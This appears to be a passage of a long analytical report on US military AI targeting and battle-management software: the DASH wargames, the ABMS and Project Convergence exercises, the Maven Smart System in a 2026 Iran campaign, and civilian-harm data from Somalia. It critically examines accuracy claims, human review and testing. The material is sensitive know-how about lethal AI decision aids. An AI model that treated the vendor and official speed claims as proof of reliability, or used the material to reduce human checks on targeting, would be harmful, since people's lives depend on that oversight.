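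The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people, but it did not publish a figure for the people's accuracy. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%, but no one has reported running the corrected version.

Some of the software's advantage came from covering equipment that the crews had never studied. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, the RC-135 reconnaissance plane comes to mind first, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Mucheberger had no training on the other services' systems. Software helps a crew without that training by suggesting the satellite, but a crew with a few weeks of training might have thought of it too.

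### Plans that were subtly wrong

In September 2025 Claude said that some of the machine plans from DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable." Claude's example was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when clouds could hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* attributed this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Claude's example is a different kind of mistake, because the weapon existed and suited the target but the software had not taken the weather into account. A battle manager would probably notice an invented missile on the list, but could much more easily overlook that a real one was wrong for that day's weather.

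The cause may have been the data. Henley acknowledged in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation did not fully include weather at any point in the 2025 series. In DASH 3, the staff announced closed airfields and delays manually, a practice called white carding. If they did the same in DASH 2, a tool that read only the simulator's data could not have accounted for the cloud. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, also saw tools fail to recognize particular messages, and took this as a sign that the Air Force should organize its data better.

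Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances," and said that software for real operations would take longer to write. Until then, a person would have to check that each plan was viable. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, suggested giving AI only narrow tasks at first, so that people would have a good idea of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

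Cropsey's safeguard works best when the software proposes something familiar. But Match Effectors is meant to suggest options the crew would not have considered, and Mucheberger's comments suggest that crews are least prepared to check those. An air battle manager may know that clouds defeat an infrared seeker but not what defeats a destroyer's missile or a cyber tool.

### DASH 3: which course of action

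DASH 3 began in September 2025 and tested the Generate Battle Courses of Action function. The Air Force had held a software sprint on the same function a year earlier, according to Brown in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*. In DASH 3, six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or diverting aircraft from a damaged base. In others, the crews had to investigate a strange radio signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

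People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of the results were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool.

Ohlund said the tools produced plans in "under one minute" and were "up to 90% faster" than people. The two figures don't match, because taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves about 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute would require saving about 95%. One figure may cover only the calculation and the other the work around it, but the Air Force has not explained the difference. Either way, the software was at least several times faster than the crews.

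The Air Force did not say how many plans it scored. If each percentage is simply the share of plans that were valid, a rate that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 plans (10 valid), and one that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 (28 valid). Even with samples that small, such a large gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance, provided the plans were independent. The doubts about the result concern which tool and which people the Air Force compared.

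The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and luck can inflate a top score just as random simulator errors can inflate the score of the best plan. If all seven teams' tools had a true rate of 90% and judges scored 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right would be about 76%. Luck could therefore add several points to the winner's score, but it could not turn a 48% tool into a 97% one. The other tools' scores matter more. If the tools' scores ranged from 60% to 97%, a commander would have to know before the battle which tool to trust.

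The winning team also prepared its data unusually well. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the company had "normalized all the data," adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written descriptions for its software. The reported planning time does not appear to include that work. In a war, someone would have to repeat it, perhaps with help from software such as STITCHES, whenever new weapons or orders arrived in an unfamiliar format.

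The crews worked under conditions that favored the machines. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave them an hour and kept them under pressure. Many participants forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget." One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews could not use their usual classified networks and performance data, so they worked with unclassified approximations.

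The same crews would probably have done better than 48% on ordinary airstrikes with familiar systems. Ohlund explained that the problems were harder because future battles will cross the services' boundaries, which is a fair reason. On that view, the experiment is good evidence that software can help people who must plan quickly with equipment they barely know, but much weaker evidence about whether software would beat a practiced crew at the job it trains for.

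Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations. Giving the tools a fixed set of checked documents probably helped. Even so, Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out.

### MASH and the July 2026 DASH

In May 2026 MASH ran the three functions in sequence, with a different company's tool for each and AFRL's orchestrator between them. Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

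Errors accumulate when the three tools are used in sequence. If each tool is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing later corrects a mistake, the whole sequence is right about 73% of the time. For the sequence to be right 97% of the time, each tool would have to be right about 99% of the time. The Air Force published no error rate for MASH, so it is unclear whether the combined tools were as accurate as the best one had been alone.

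Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was continuing but early trends showed a "significant acceleration" in decisions. One participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the tool it could finish five or six in that time.

That is a much smaller gain than most of the DASH 2 figures, and it may be closer to what a headquarters would experience. If an hour-long tasking consists of 50 minutes building options and ten minutes choosing one, software that builds the options instantly still leaves the ten minutes of choosing, so the tasking can be at most six times faster. Sochia's comparison also includes a week of practice, as in DASH 1. AFRL's Elizabeth Frost noticed that the crews submitted more and better courses of action in the second week, which she attributed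 to their work with the developers, who were changing the tools while the crews learned them.

The next DASH was scheduled for July 13 to 23, 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event*. A Guardian led a combined crew of Space Force and Air Force personnel. The rules of engagement could change during a run, and Ohlund said the experiment "focused on game theory." In Henley's account, Ohlund describes ambiguous problems in which battle managers had to act first, weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer."

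The Air Force published no speed or accuracy figures for this experiment. Problems of this kind are also harder to score. In the north-south attack described earlier, the best strategy was to attack in the north one time in three. A judge who sees a single plan to attack in the north can't tell whether the crew followed that strategy or just preferred the north. Judges would have to see many decisions by the same crew, or ask the crew how likely it was to choose each option.

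AFRL also introduced software that scored runs as they happened, so companies could see immediately how their tools had affected the crew. Quick scores help developers fix mistakes, but they also let developers tune a tool to the scenario being tested, so a fair final test would need problems the developers had not seen.

The Air Force planned to continue these wargames through the rest of 2026, but no results from a later one seem to have come out by early December.

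### What a stronger trial would report

The announcements compare the software's errors with those of unaided people. They don't report how good crews' final decisions are when they use the software, which is the most important result for a human-machine team. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are valid. A crew that rejects 20 of the 30 faulty ones and none of the valid ones accepts 80 recommendations, of which 10, or 12.5%, are faulty. If the crew approved everything, 30% of the recommendations it accepted would be faulty. A trial should therefore score crews alone, software alone, and crews using software on the same problems.

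It should also report every tool's results, with the numbers of crews, problems and plans behind each percentage. It should measure time from the arrival of a problem to the commander's decision, and separately list any hours spent preparing data. To separate the effect of the software from that of practice, the organizers could randomly assign fresh crews to work with or without the software. Some problems should be ones the crews train for.

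People more independent of the sponsor should score the plans. The ABMS team created the Transformational Model, led the experiments and announced the results, while a wing of AFRL collected data on the crews. The Air Force has not said who decided whether a plan was valid, or whether those judges knew which plans came from software. The judges were not necessarily biased, but "tactically valid" is a matter of judgment, and officers who hope the tools will succeed may judge a doubtful plan generously. The organizers could put all the plans in one format, remove any sign of their origin and give them to at least two outside judges, then report how often the judges agreed.

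Because judges often check only whether a plan could work, the trial should also run each plan many times in a simulator against an enemy that reacts. It should report targets destroyed, aircraft lost and civilians harmed. Including rejected plans would also test the judges. If those plans did as well as approved ones, either the judges' standard or the simulator would be wrong.

A dozen or so plans in each group are enough to detect a gap as wide as 48% to 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% at the usual significance level, the organizers would need about 290 independent plans from each group. At 19 minutes per plan, 290 plans would take about 92 hours of crew time, so four crews could finish them in three eight-hour days.

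## Live exercises that joined the parts

The Las Vegas crews fought a simulated battle. In a few larger exercises, the services have connected planning software to real radars, aircraft and guns and fired at flying targets. The best documented is a 2020 Air Force exercise that used DARPA's translation and pairing tools together.

### Six drones over New Mexico

The Air Force calls its ABMS exercises "on-ramps." The first, in December 2019, focused on sharing sensor data, and users objected that they could not use it to direct any action. The second ran from August 31 to September 4, 2020, with the main attack on September 3. About 1,500 military personnel and 60 industry teams took part, according to Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force's second test* (2020).

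In the scenario, Russia moves against US interests abroad, attacks American computer networks and satellites, and then launches six cruise missiles at the United States. Six BQM-167 target drones stood in for the missiles over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Commanders followed them from a temporary control center at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moving from Situational Awareness to C2* (2020) describes the procedure that ABMS was supposed to replace. Someone watching a radar phones in the speed, altitude and heading of approaching bombers. Others type reports into a chat service, and staff put tanker data into PowerPoint slides. A colonel hears all this by phone and decides whether the country is at risk. By then, about 12 minutes may have passed. In the exercise, software merged data from more than 60 sensors into one display.

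The table below combines DARPA's account of the response with those of reporters.

| Step | What happened | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Sensors reported each drone's speed, altitude and heading | Software |
| Identify | Anduril's Lattice program classified objects as cruise missiles and alerted an operator | Software |
| Find options | ACK analyzed thousands of options and recommended assets and a command-and-control "play" | Software |
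| Choose | The mission commander selected the play | Person |
| Send orders | ACK passed the play to a command application and a ground-based fire control system | Software |
| Cue the weapons | Automatic messages went out over Link 16, with STITCHES carrying data between systems | Software |
| Authorize | Air Force battle managers at Andrews gave the "go" | People |
| Accept the task | The weapon's operator accepted it, on screen in about half the cases | Person |

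The rows may not all refer to the same shot. In DARPA's account, the play sent fighters to intercept the missiles. The shot that made the news came from an Army howitzer, which destroyed a drone with a guided projectile that can fly at five times the speed of sound. DARPA does not say whether ACK recommended the howitzer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, several weapons were being tested to see whether each could defend a base against cruise missiles, so the test plan may have determined which weapon fired at which drone.

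Preston Dunlap, the chief architect of ABMS, said that in about half the cases the order to strike with a particular weapon traveled "machine to machine," without a phone call or chat message. The order automatically included the target's position. "So, there's no mistakes. No human error," Dunlap said. Automatic transfer does prevent copying errors, but it doesn't correct errors in the track itself.

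Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the howitzer's kill chain took "seconds, not minutes or hours," but gave no exact time. He also declined to say whether the defenders had stopped all six drones. The publicly known results therefore include one howitzer kill and hits by air-to-air missiles fired from a drone and from the ground, but no success rate.

### Scripts, patches and dropped links

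The exercise followed a rehearsed four-phase script, according to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020). Accounts differ on how much of the enemy interference was real. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the exercise included jamming and laser dazzling of real American satellites, while Breaking Defense described both as events in the scenario. Neither reported any jamming of Link 16, which carried the cues to the weapons.

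Unplanned failures were a better test. Links between the four test ranges kept dropping out. "It was something we fought with all day," Roper said, blaming the weather for some of the dropouts. In a practice run, some data arrived up to five minutes late over the military's secret-level network. Programmers fixed the delay before the main event.

Those programmers came from the participating companies and worked alongside the officers in the control center. During the dry run, they could correct a fault in the code and send out a patch in about a minute. A Northern Command official said the capability had not existed six weeks earlier. DARPA's staff approved and hosted ACK and STITCHES on a secure network within days. The exercise is good evidence that a large, well-supported team can connect many systems quickly, but an air defense unit at war would not have dozens of companies' developers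 in the room. DARPA also did not say how many people had prepared the STITCHES connections, so the exercise can't show how much labor the toolchain saved.

The two most senior officials disagreed about the AI. Gen. Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said "I am not a skeptic after watching today" and was impressed that the software's confidence rose with repeated observations of the threat. But six drones of one type stood in for the missiles, so this is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar missile. Roper thought the tools that generated courses of action needed more work, saying "I would not give it the check box." His reservation is more convincing because he was promoting the program.

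VanHerck expected the shared cloud system to be in service within a year. DARPA did not report that the connection between ACK, STITCHES and the weapons stayed in place after the exercise.

### Project Convergence and the 20-second claim

The Army held its own version that month at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that Project Convergence 2020 was set in 2035 and ended with live fire on September 23. The exercise's pairing software, FIRESTORM, took in reconnaissance data, recommended a weapon and sent that weapon its task.

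Maj. Gen. John George, who commanded the Army's development laboratories, described the sequence to Warrior Maven. A drone recognized a target automatically and sent the information over the network. FIRESTORM then matched "the right shooter to the right target," and a human operator ordered the shot.

Army officials quoted impressive times for this, but not consistent ones.

| Exercise | Old process | New process | Who gave the figures |
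|---|---|---|---|
| ABMS | About 12 minutes | "Seconds" | Northern Command officials and Roper |
| Project Convergence | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | U.S. Army |
| Project Convergence | Up to 20 minutes | 20 seconds "in some cases" | Developers, in Fox News |

The two Army comparisons imply speed-ups of about 37 and 60 times. The first measures how long the technology took to get information back to the soldier, while the second covers the whole process from sensor to weapon. The second also compares the slowest old case with the fastest new one, which exaggerates the usual gain. The ABMS figures cover different intervals too, because the 12 minutes end when a colonel can judge the threat and Roper's seconds end with an attack. None of the officials said how many runs the figures came from.

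FIRESTORM's task was also easy. The Army planned the demonstrations around two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020). That left only four possible assignments, which an experienced sergeant could compare without a computer, so the exercise mainly tested the links.

The links did not always work smoothly. Roque (2020) watched the final demonstration with the Army's leaders and reported in *Lessons learned* that there were "multiple misfires along the way" in an event that brought together 34 technologies. Engineers monitored the code that passed targeting data, and programmers changed FIRESTORM on the spot. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman told The Washington Times (2020) that they could do this because the government owned the software and did not need a company's permission.

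Soldiers first used FIRESTORM themselves at a later Project Convergence, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. FIRESTORM's program manager, Ketula Patel, said the software had worked with a single decision node the year before, and the team now wanted to see whether it "provided the right recommendation" when many factors were involved. The Army was evidently advertising FIRESTORM's speed before it had tested how good the software's recommendations were in complicated situations.

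### Later exercises across the services

By 2024 Project Convergence included the other services and several allies. Coffman told The American Legion (2024) that a new data bridge let sensors in any service pass data to weapons in every service, and that the amount of data had increased tenfold. If so, this connection was much broader than the one at Yuma, but the amount of data does not show whether software chose the right weapon.

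The 2025 exercise ran from February to April, mostly in the California desert, with an Air Force operations center in Nevada taking part. *Air Force, Army shaping the future of C2, together* (Brown, 2025) describes it as work on connecting air and missile defenses across services and countries. Translating data was still difficult. One speaker, quoted in NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command, control goal*, said the Army's problem had been "boxes that talk to boxes that talk to other boxes." To use the data, people had to pull it out of one box, translate it, and translate it again to put it back. By then, the Army had asked companies to design a new way of organizing its data, five years after STITCHES linked old and new systems for the Air Force.

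In July 2026 soldiers in the field at Fort Irwin, California, used that effort's successor, a set of networks and software called Next Generation Command and Control (Lee, 2026, *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*). A month later GAO published an audit of the program. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but had not identified which units would get the equipment in which year. GAO also asked for a preliminary estimate of the full program's cost. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations and said the Army had already taken steps, DefenseScoop reported.

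The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) are another series, and they come closer to ordinary use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs them about every three months on operational networks with live data, and joint kill webs are one of their three subjects. Commands can keep the software that works. US Central Command told GAO that tools demonstrated in one GIDE event had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Several commands also adopted a connection between two data systems that immediately shows planners whether supplies can support a course of action.

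The tenfold figure comes from the command whose output it describes, and GAO did not report how many of the additional targets were correctly identified. Officers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs a similar series of experiments, said their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 with better AI. Over a 24-hour day, that would be an increase from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds, so people would have less time to check each target even if the tools were accurate.

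### What the auditors found

GAO has criticized ABMS and CJADC2 since early in the programs. Defense Daily's *GAO Calls Out Air Force's ABMS Project for 'Lack of Business Case'* covered one of the first critical reports. In *Battle Management* (2023), GAO reported that the Pentagon and the Air Force were still defining what they wanted to build.

In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* that the capability joined existing applications and data feeds, and that combatant commands were using it. Officials did not say exactly where.

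GAO's 2025 audit explains why outsiders cannot easily judge such an announcement. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal 2025 but had no framework to guide the investments or measure progress. Several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter," but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 requirements document replaced it with 12 functions, including generating courses of action and selecting the best.

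Translation software cannot remove some of the obstacles GAO lists. Australia and Japan cannot join the same network without a data-sharing agreement between them, even if each has one with the United States. A network of five countries needs ten such agreements, and the United States is a party to only four. Classification rules cause similar delays within the American forces. GAO also found that the organizations running experiments did not share their lessons widely, so others may be solving the same problems again.

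The Pentagon agreed to share lessons and address the obstacles. It only partly agreed that it needed a new framework, because it expected an existing process for managing groups of programs to do that job once that process matured. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open. In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) reported progress in sharing data with allies but found a similar gap, because the Air Force was developing the architecture for those connections without clearly defined standards for a minimum viable release or full capability.

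The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, examined whether the products were ready in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, which covers fiscal 2024. That year, only one part of ABMS had an operational test scheduled, which is a trial under realistic conditions. That part, Cloud-Based Command and Control, gives American and Canadian air defenders a single air picture with automated decision aids, much like the display in the 2020 exercise. The Air Force had released a new version every quarter since June 2023, but its testers postponed a planned assessment of the sixth because the software was immature. Four years after the howitzer shot, no part of ABMS had completed an operational test. DOT&E expected to assess the air defense software in a classified report in fiscal 2026.

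Many systems fail at that stage. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that only four of the 11 systems it could rate for effectiveness were fully effective. Only three of 13 were suitable for use, and the others often fell short because of poor reliability. The report covers many kinds of military systems, so these rates are only a rough guide to how kill-web software would do. But they are a reason not to treat a successful demonstration as proof that a system is ready.

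DOT&E has also begun coordinating assessments of whole kill chains that involve more than one service. In fiscal 2025 it sent Congress two reports on the Joint Fires Network, Indo-Pacific Command's system for planning attacks with weapons from several services. Such assessments need dependable connections between test ranges, which the Air Force lacked in 2020. According to DOT&E's *T&E Resources*, work to expand those connections is still under way.

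## Battle management software in operational use

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the Pentagon, is the most widely used battle management software in the US military. It did not come from ABMS or DARPA's kill-web programs. Maven brings data from many sources onto one screen, finds possible targets, suggests weapons to use against them and sends the task to a unit. US forces used it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran, but there is little public evidence of how well it worked.

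### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to analyze drone video automatically. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon approved it after a demonstration in which a $120,000 model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Google was the first technology partner. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Google left in 2018 after protests and Palantir took its place. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps then helped turn the project into a tool for headquarters staff in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*.

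A 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the budget. Senior official James Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

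A new license made Maven available to the entire Marine Corps on October 1. Before then, only certain Marine commands could use it, and only on the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has its own version of Maven.

Many Maven users probably never choose a target. The Marines, for example, also use it to file situation reports, which they used to prepare by hand. But users who do choose targets are making lethal decisions. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, thinks they should train as they would for a weapons system, according to Hvylya. The Army began adding Maven to its courses in March 2026 (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

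### How a target moves through Maven

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. The video enters Maven. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the number has grown since. Engineers have mapped each source to Palantir's shared data model, so Maven can show a radar track and a satellite image of the same place together.

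Computer-vision models search the video for objects they were trained to recognize, label them and record their positions. A yellow box appears around the launcher on the operator's screen. Tech Brew reported that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Newer models are probably better, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a later figure.

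The next step is to nominate the launcher as a target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, an operator does this by selecting the detection, so a person has at least looked at it first. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* instead describes software that can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour to its users, or one every 3.6 seconds.

The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then suggests weapons. CSIS describes an operator selecting one target and comparing nearby strike assets by the time each would need and other constraints. If the software also considers targets one at a time, it can use up the only aircraft suited to the next target, a mistake that greedy methods make in weapon-target assignment. Palantir has not published the software's method.

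Once the operator approves an option, the task goes to the unit that will carry it out. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the procedure at a Palantir conference as "Left click, right click, left click," according to *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*. He also said that Maven comes up with a "course of action." In context, that seems to mean choosing a weapon for one target, a much narrower task than planning how tankers, jammers and bombers will work together.

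Palantir has tried a process with fewer steps. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported from conversations with the company in May 2026 that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the effector. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval by phone or tablet. This is the vendor's account of what its platform can do, and it doesn't show that US units fight this way.

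Stanley said that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems, which took hours. Stanley said the time had fallen significantly but gave no new figure. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number of systems in September as "six, eight, ten."

### What language models do

Computer vision finds objects such as launchers in images, but much intelligence arrives as text. Officials told Terrill's outlet that the military uses Maven to process about six million pages a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people an eight-hour day. Language models are the obvious tool for searching and summarizing this text, but staff can check only a small fraction of the results against the originals.

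The models are replaceable. Janes reported that NATO's version supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and was deploying frontier models tuned for military use. There is no public evidence that a language model chooses targets or weapons in Maven, but a model's summary that leaves out a warning about a building could still affect which targets a person approves.

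### Other systems in or near service

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is at an earlier stage than Maven and is still in field exercises. In October the Army chose nine companies to build command-and-control software, according to a report that Terrill cites.

TITAN, an Army ground station that combines data from satellites, aircraft and other sensors to locate targets for long-range weapons, is closer to delivery. The Army placed $192 million in production orders for it (Smith, 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*). Palantir leads the work, and Anduril handles the hardware.

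| Software | Status in late 2026 | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | In use across the services | Pairing, using data connections that engineers built beforehand |
| Next Generation Command and Control | In field exercises | Data exchange |
| TITAN | In production | Combining sensor data to locate targets |
| Cloud-Based Command and Control | Regular releases, operational assessment pending | A shared air picture with decision aids |
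| Thunderforge | In use at two combatant commands | Courses of action |
| STITCHES | Supported by a small Air Force team | Generating translators |

Software performs all three tasks somewhere in the US military, but no single system is known to do all of them well.

### Operation Epic Fury

Terrill reported that defense officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the campaign's first 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Stanley later said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

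Both figures are official statements about the number of targets, and neither shows what Maven contributed to each attack. In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) wrote that Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 strikes. Support could mean that Maven found an unknown target, or only that someone used it to schedule an attack on an air base that had been on a target list for years. Air campaigns usually start with known, fixed sites, so many of the first 2,000 targets were probably already known.

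The pace was probably limited by aircraft, munitions and the time people needed to review each strike, rather than by finding targets. The opening attacks proceeded at about 21 targets an hour, a fiftieth of the nomination rate that Sandboxx gives. At the September conference, Stanley was concerned about whether supply chains could sustain such a pace for months.

Neither account reports how many attacks hit the wrong target, and the strike on a school in Minab has made that question more urgent. Critics at a September hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

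The most specific account of a benefit concerns a different tool, which warns aircrews. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were in danger on the first day of the campaign. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get Top Secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A small team built AI "bots" that converted the relevant data to the lower Secret level and delivered it in two to three seconds, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*.

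An aircraft flying at 100 meters per second covers at least 120 kilometers in the time the old process took, enough to enter a missile battery's range before the warning arrives. The benefit Conley described is therefore plausible. The bots also reduced the kind of classification delay that GAO had found.

Conley said the command had data indicating the tool "saved a lot of aircraft," but did not present the data. By the time of the hearing, Iranian fire had brought down two US aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. To estimate how many more would have been lost without the tool, an analyst would need to know which crews changed course because of a warning and how likely they were to be hit if they hadn't. Conley also said people were "on the loop," which usually means they supervise and can intervene but do not approve each message. If a bot released something that should have stayed Top Secret,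 a supervisor would have had only seconds to stop it.

### Early use in Somalia

The best available evidence on civilian harm comes from a study of much older software. Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, published the study in November 2026, and The Intercept carried it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Airwars collects local reports of strikes and civilian casualties and grades how well each case is sourced. The study compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at an air base there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept version, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

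| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Chance could explain the change in the last row. If that row means roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same.

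The quality of the reports adds more uncertainty. The two minimums total 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the whole period since 2007, has a minimum of only 91 in cases that were fairly well sourced or that US forces confirmed. Unless Airwars has regraded cases since then, the study must include some with weaker sourcing.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of the many other things that changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Attacks were already becoming more frequent before Maven arrived. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in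 Somalia* (2017) quoted a count of 17 strikes in a little over five months under Trump, compared with 29 in more than seven years under Barack Obama. The yearly rate under Trump was roughly ten times higher.

Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and more strikes will kill more civilians even if each one is as careful as before. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, a narrower claim than the headlines made. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that AI increased harm. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, a task Shabibi called "nigh impossible." The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven.

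Official casualty counts can't settle the question either. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Palantir responded to the new study by saying that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war," but gave no figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

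Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The early models were often inaccurate, with detection rates below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, but in this case Maven detected the vehicle correctly. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in identifying the people inside, which a better vehicle detector would not have prevented.

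### What survives of DARPA's plan

DARPA wanted forces to combine systems in new ways during a battle, including systems that nobody had connected before. With Maven, engineers connect the sources first, and people at a headquarters then choose among the options those connections allow. Maven is closest to what DARPA's 2018 roadmap calls the adaptive kill web.

A central platform avoids the handoffs between eight or nine systems, but its failure affects everyone who relies on it. Commands can reduce this risk by running separate copies near their forces. Mazol said the Pentagon wants secure computing power in its priority theaters and in containers at the front. A shortage of secure computing power is currently one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

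Several of DARPA's ideas are in use. STITCHES still generates translators for the Air Force. Maven compares a commander's options for striking a target, as ACK was supposed to do, although no public record traces Maven to ACK. ACK's marketplace and the complete DBM system for aircraft cut off from headquarters have no known fielded descendants, so a crew that loses its link to Maven has no known onboard replacement.

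## Testing and certifying combinations formed at run time

Testers normally examine a weapon in the form troops will use. Engineers freeze the design, testers run trials, and a senior official approves that version. Fortunato traced this practice to a long-standing Pentagon assumption that superior forces need uniform weapons in fixed configurations, with requirements projected 30 years or more ahead. If the hardware and software stay the same, a trial in Arizona in March is evidence about the weapon in the Pacific in October.

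That reasoning fails when software chooses the configuration during a mission. A Navy radar, an Air Force command post and an Army missile battery may each have passed their own tests, but nobody may ever have run them together. A kill web offers many possible chains, which makes it hard to destroy but also hard to test.

### Counting the trials

Suppose a force has ten sensors, eight command posts and twelve weapons, and any of them can work together. They can form 10 × 8 × 12 = 960 different chains of one sensor, one command post and one weapon.

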